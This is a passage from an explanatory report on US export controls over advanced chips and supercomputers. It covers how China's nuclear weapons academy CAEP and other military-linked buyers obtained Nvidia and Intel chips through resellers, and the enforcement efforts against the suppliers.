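At least one American company, Cadence Design Systems of California, went on supplying NUDT after 2015. Cadence makes software and hardware for designing chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay more than $140 million. Its Chinese subsidiary had supplied NUDT, which went by the alias Central South CAD Center, and employees at the subsidiary knew who the customer was. Their knowledge made the case much easier to prove than one against a supplier that did not know the alias was NUDT's.

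### The rule of October 2022

Until 2022 the US government mostly responded to China's military supercomputing by adding buyers to the Entity List. On 7 October 2022 it returned to controlling products as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence to send the most powerful computing chips, or computers containing them, to anyone in China, and said it would presume denial for most applications. It argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve its weapons calculations, including those for nuclear weapons. It also said that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it harder to tell which goods were for a forbidden use, a problem that controlling the chips themselves avoids.

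BIS also set rules for supercomputers, which it defined as systems that can perform at least 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, or 200 with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and the space is a little under half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. The 64-bit threshold is roughly half a million times the 190,000 MTOPS limit the United States set in 2002, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

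Under the new end-use control, a seller needs a licence for a wide range of items, including many less powerful chips, if it knows that they will help to build, run or repair such a supercomputer in China. BIS again presumes that it will deny the application. A matching foreign direct product rule extends the control to goods made abroad with American technology. BIS expected five extra licence applications a year from the supercomputer control, compared with 1,600 from the new controls on chips.

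The supercomputer control again raises the problem of what the seller knows. For sales through a reseller, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called it good practice to ask who the final user would be. If the reseller had no customer yet, the seller could try to get a written promise that the reseller would follow the rules. BIS updated the chip and supercomputer controls in October 2023.

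The last part of the rule dealt with 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. BIS marked their entries with a "footnote 4", which applies a wider version of the foreign direct product rule, so a much larger range of foreign-made items now needs a licence when one of the 28 is involved in the transaction. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts depend on American technology but are made elsewhere, so ordinary export controls would not stop them.

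Neither CAEP nor any of its ten affiliates is among the 28. The "9th Academy" whose 772 Research Institute is on the list belongs to the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation and is not the former Ninth Academy. The 28 include NUDT and all seven national supercomputing centres listed in 2015 and 2021. BIS chose the 28 from listings made between 2015 and 2021 and did not explain why it left out CAEP, which designs the weapons.

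The omission matters less for machines of 100 petaflops or more, and for the most powerful chips, which the new chip controls cover for every buyer in China even when a foreign factory makes them. The gap remains for ordinary foreign-made chips in a smaller machine, which could still be very useful to CAEP. A 50-petaflop computer falls outside the definition, but its peak speed is about 50,000 times the million MTOPS that the Cox committee thought a complete three-dimensional weapons model would need. CAEP's listing would require a licence for American-made chips whatever the computer's size. A seller of foreign-made chips would need a licence only if the chips met one of the other tests, and NUDT would face a stricter rule than CAEP for the same purchase.

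### Affiliates the list does not name

In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending Entity List restrictions to any foreign company owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations. The rule was meant to cover companies that BIS could not add to the list fast enough. The shares of several listed owners would count together towards the 50 percent. An exporter that could not work out who owned a customer would have to settle the question or get a licence.

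The rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. (The eCFR text of July 2026 prints the rule among the current regulations, so a reader could easily think that it applies.)

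If the suspension ends, a new company in which CAEP holds a majority will face the same licence requirement as CAEP from the day it opens. At present BIS must first find and list such a company, and it did not list the ten affiliates until 2020. The rule would not cover an independent reseller, or a company that CAEP runs or works with but does not own. It might not have covered some of the ten affiliates either, since BIS described them as owned by, operated by "or directly affiliated with" the academy.

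### Renting chips abroad

The controls described so far concern goods and services supplied to a buyer, but a customer who rents time on a computer abroad receives only the results. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power in this way was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that would have required a licence to ship to it in China.

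The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, narrows this exception. A seller now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to organisations headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The data centre's owner needs one if it starts providing such a service later. BIS judges applications case by case. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

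Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. An operator cannot stay below it by splitting the work among linked data centres.

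For CAEP, the rule closes off large-scale renting from foreign companies that use advanced American chips. The ban on supporting nuclear weapons work already required American cloud companies to get a licence if they knew they were helping its weapons designers. The academy would presumably hesitate to run secret weapons codes on a foreign company's computers, but it could run unclassified physics or train AI models there. It could still rent a useful amount without reaching the threshold. By Nvidia's published figures, 760 H100s have a peak speed of about 50 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, the kind that physics simulations commonly use.

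## How did CAEP obtain American chips despite the ban?

CAEP bought the chips from resellers in China, most of them small companies. *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* (Lin and Strumpf, Wall Street Journal, 29 January 2023) counted at least a dozen purchases of chips from Intel, Nvidia and other American companies in two and a half years. The reporters read CAEP's procurement documents to see what it had bought, and its research papers to see which chips its scientists were using.

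### The tenders and the papers

Many of the chips went to CAEP's laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of how liquids and gases flow. This broad field includes the modelling of nuclear explosions. Some of the chips came inside complete computing systems, and the documents list supercomputing among the uses.

In November 2020, five months after BIS adopted its presumption of denial for CAEP, the academy invited bids for computing systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips. Four of the 49 were V100s, which Nvidia designed for data centres. Lin and Strumpf write that suppliers filled most of CAEP's tenders, but do not say whether anyone filled this one.

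None of the chips were from the newest generation, launched in the previous two years. Most were 7- to 14-nanometre chips (a rough label for how finely a factory can make the circuits), many of which China had trouble mass-producing itself. But they were easy to buy. Taobao, one of China's largest shopping sites, offered versions of the Intel Xeon Gold processors and Nvidia GeForce RTX graphics cards that CAEP had bought.

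The second method found at least 34 CAEP papers from the previous decade that mentioned American chips. More of the research probably used them, because scientists often don't name their processor. Nuclear experts judged that at least seven of the papers could have applications in maintaining a nuclear stockpile. Six were about inertial confinement fusion, which reproduces some of the physics of a hydrogen bomb on a tiny scale, and the seventh was relevant to fluid dynamics and explosions. For one paper, published in March 2022, the scientists used an Intel Core i7-7800X processor and a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, which a gamer might have had at home.

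### What the findings leave open

The investigation is good evidence that American chips reached a nuclear weapons institute 23 years after the United States put it on the Entity List, but much weaker evidence of what the institute calculated with them. CAEP would not publish its weapons codes, so the papers cover only its open research, and a tender for a computer doesn't show which programs will run on it. The fusion papers come closest to weapons work. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who reviewed them for the Journal, said countries use such experiments to refine the codes with which they maintain their weapons, but this doesn't establish that any of these chips ran a warhead simulation.

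Lin and Strumpf also cite a 2017 paper in which researchers at the IAPCM, CAEP's warhead-design institute, described the key role of Intel chips in the Tianhe-2 supercomputer and in nuclear reactor analysis. The paper shows that the warhead designers were interested in Tianhe-2, but because it is about reactors, it does not show who used the machine for the nuclear explosive activities that BIS suspected.

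The reporters found no sale by Intel or Nvidia to CAEP. Some later accounts went further than the evidence. The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* said CAEP probably used shell companies, but the Journal described resellers. The remark about shell companies came from Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, who was speaking about the Chinese military and its suppliers in general.

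Some of the sales may not have broken American law. CAEP's listing covers every American-made chip but only some foreign-made ones, so an Intel processor from a factory in Arizona would have needed a licence, while a graphics chip from a factory in Taiwan might not have. The Wire China, a business magazine, explained in July 2026 that Chinese companies can legally sell some Nvidia products to listed universities if the goods come from outside the United States, fall below certain speeds and contain few controlled parts. The Journal did not trace where any of CAEP's chips came from, so its article does not show how many of the dozen purchases were violations.

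### Four V100s against two thresholds

The four V100s in the 2020 tender show roughly how much computing power a small order can provide. Nvidia lists each at a peak speed of 7 to 8 trillion double-precision (64-bit) operations a second, depending on the version. The table compares the four chips with the Cox committee's figure for a complete three-dimensional weapons model and with BIS's 2022 definition of a supercomputer.

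| Computer or threshold | Trillions of operations a second |
|---|---|
| One GeForce GTX 1080 Ti | About 0.35 |
| Cox committee, 1999: 1,000,000 MTOPS | 1 |
| Four V100s | About 30 |
| BIS supercomputer definition, 2022 | 100,000 |

By these figures, the four V100s are about thirty times as fast as the committee thought a designer would need. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's figure counts only 64-bit operations on decimal numbers, while the MTOPS formula also counted whole-number arithmetic, gave shorter numbers less weight and discounted the extra processors in a machine. But a single V100 would exceed a million MTOPS several times over, so the discount for the other three does not change the conclusion.

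A weapons code needs memory as well as peak speed. Four V100s together have at most 128 gigabytes. A three-dimensional model with a billion cells uses 8 gigabytes for each quantity it stores, so the chips could hold at most sixteen numbers per cell. Tracking the neutrons alone can take far more, and the program would then have to keep fetching data from slower memory elsewhere in the computer. A two-dimensional model with a million cells should fit easily.

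Four V100s reach about one three-thousandth of the peak double-precision speed in BIS's 2022 definition of a supercomputer, and CAEP would need roughly 13,000 of them to meet it. The V100 is also too slow to fall under the controls on advanced chips that BIS introduced in October 2022. An order like CAEP's is therefore unlawful only because of who the buyer is, and a seller could supply the same chips to most other customers in China without a licence.

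Gaming cards are less suited to running a weapons code than they might appear. The GTX 1080 Ti contains the same chip as the Tesla P40, a data-centre product, as The Register points out, but both perform double-precision arithmetic at only one thirty-second of their single-precision speed. They are better suited to image processing and AI. Even so, one such card has about a third of the speed in the top row of the committee's table.

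### Who should have checked the buyer?

Nvidia told the Journal that the chips in CAEP's research were general-purpose graphics chips of the kind found in personal computers, and that no company could keep track of where millions of PCs ended up. This is a reasonable explanation for the GTX 1080 Ti but a less convincing one for the V100, which went into servers and had far fewer buyers. Intel said it complied with export rules and that its distributors and customers had to as well.

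BIS said that American and foreign sellers were responsible for checking that their goods did not reach listed organisations, but that finding out who finally received a mass-market product was "a large undertaking". Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, called the restrictions "insanely difficult to enforce" on transactions overseas. Chip makers sold $556 billion of chips worldwide in 2021, over a third of them to buyers in China, and CAEP's orders would have been a tiny fraction of that.

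Ian Stewart, who runs the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, wanted to stop distributors from selling this technology when they don't know who will use it. That seems practical for data-centre chips, because distributors handle fewer orders and each is worth more, but for graphics cards sold on Taobao it would mean checking the identity of every gamer who buys one.

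Manufacturers already impose a version of Stewart's rule by contract. Shandong Yiran, one of more than 120 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners, told The Wire China that it had signed an agreement not to sell Nvidia products to customers on the American blacklist. Yet the magazine found that at least 23 of the partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that the United States had listed for military ties. Winning a bid doesn't prove that a company delivered anything, and some of the contracts may not have involved Nvidia products. Nvidia said that joining its partner network did not mean a company received its products, and did not answer questions about how it vetted partners.

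In Congress, Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, criticised BIS and was impatient with officials who "complain that these problems are tough". In the committee's *McCaul on Reports China’s Top Nuclear Weapons Lab Used Restricted American Tech*, he promised a thorough review of the bureau's policies and procedures. A review could show whether BIS was granting licences too freely, but the resellers who supplied CAEP had presumably never applied for one.

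### Other weapons-linked buyers since 2023

The main investigations since then have named buyers other than CAEP. The academy may have stopped buying American chips or stopped leaving public records of its purchases.

In August 2024 Swanson and Fu reported in *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* that American chips had aided Chinese research into nuclear weapons and torpedoes, according to university studies that the New York Times had reviewed. They also found more than a dozen state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted chips. C4ADS, the Washington research group that helped them, examined over 100,000 procurement documents and identified twelve such buyers after the controls of October 2022, including some on the Entity List.

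*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) contains the largest set of records. This report for the data company WireScreen covers purchasing by the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the institutions around it. It examines more than 3,800 Chinese records and identifies over 500 cases from 2019 to 2025 in which buyers sought Nvidia chips by name or specification. According to WireScreen, the buyers included NUDT, the military university that built Tianhe-2. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) adds that some of the buyers, which it does not name, worked on simulations of nuclear explosions. The records show that suppliers agreed to deliver the chips, but do not document delivery.

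The controls did cause some trouble. One listed military computing institute had to advertise again, in a different form, for American technology it had failed to obtain. Costello estimates that the military took about a year to adapt, partly by accepting lower specifications and buying through new kinds of intermediaries.

Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, called it "silly" to think that China's military relied on so few of the company's chips, since advanced AI systems typically use 100,000 or more. He also said China had plenty of chips of its own. But a congressional commission said in its November 2026 report that Chinese AI chips still trailed the more advanced American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Rizzo's point about numbers is sound for the largest AI models but much less relevant to physics simulations, which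 can make good use of a few dozen chips.

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, for example, has been on the Entity List since 2001. In April 2026 one of its institutes signed a contract worth 375,000 yuan (about $55,000) to rent computing services with at least 24 of Nvidia's A100 chips, for simulating structures and the flow of fluids. *Evaluation of Intel Max GPUs for CGYRO-based fusion simulations* (2024) rates the A100 at 9.7 trillion operations a second, so 24 of them have more than seven times the peak speed of CAEP's four V100s. The university works on aircraft, missiles and satellites, and nothing links this contract to nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that the university also bought two H200s, a much newer chip, from a Chinese supplier that October.

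The National Supercomputing Center in Jinan has a closer connection to the nuclear rules, because BIS mentioned weapons of mass destruction among its possible grounds for listing the centre in 2021. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) found that the centre awarded a contract in June 2026 for Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and small DGX Spark computers. The order was worth about $22,000, too little to add much to a supercomputer's capacity. The contract notice didn't specify how many devices the centre was buying, or whether the cards were the standard version or the slower one that Nvidia makes for China. The legal position is clearer than for CAEP's purchases, because Jinan is one of the 28 organisations to which BIS applies its wider rule on foreign-made goods.

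These sums are small, and so is the total for Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS (2026) counted at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. The group included only chips named in the documents and thinks the true figure is almost certainly higher.

### Enforcement against the suppliers

BIS has tried listing the intermediaries. In April 2024 it listed four Chinese companies for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods in support of China's military modernisation (Federal Register, 2024). Kevin Kurland, a Commerce Department enforcement official, told a Senate subcommittee that the four companies had been involved in providing AI chips to military programmes. Costello counted 374 companies in the trade he studied, so listing four could have removed only a small part of it.

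The American authorities have had more success against companies within their reach. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) puts BIS's penalties and forfeitures over smuggled semiconductor technology at nearly $420 million in the year to May 2026. More than half came from Applied Materials, which had sent chip-making equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Another large share came from Cadence, whose Chinese subsidiary had supplied NUDT. The Journal's investigation had also mentioned Cadence, because CAEP advertised in September 2022 for a company to service circuit boards that Cadence had designed. Cadence said at the time that it followed all the export rules, including those on listed organisations. Its later guilty plea did not concern CAEP.

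Prosecutors have also brought criminal cases over Nvidia chips. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with running a $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers to China, and he has pleaded not guilty. In a Florida case, they alleged that a group had shipped 400 A100s to China through other Asian countries. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS in fiscal 2027, which would double the workforce for export controls. More staff could help stop shipments before they reach China, but would have much less power over a Chinese reseller that already has the chips in stock.
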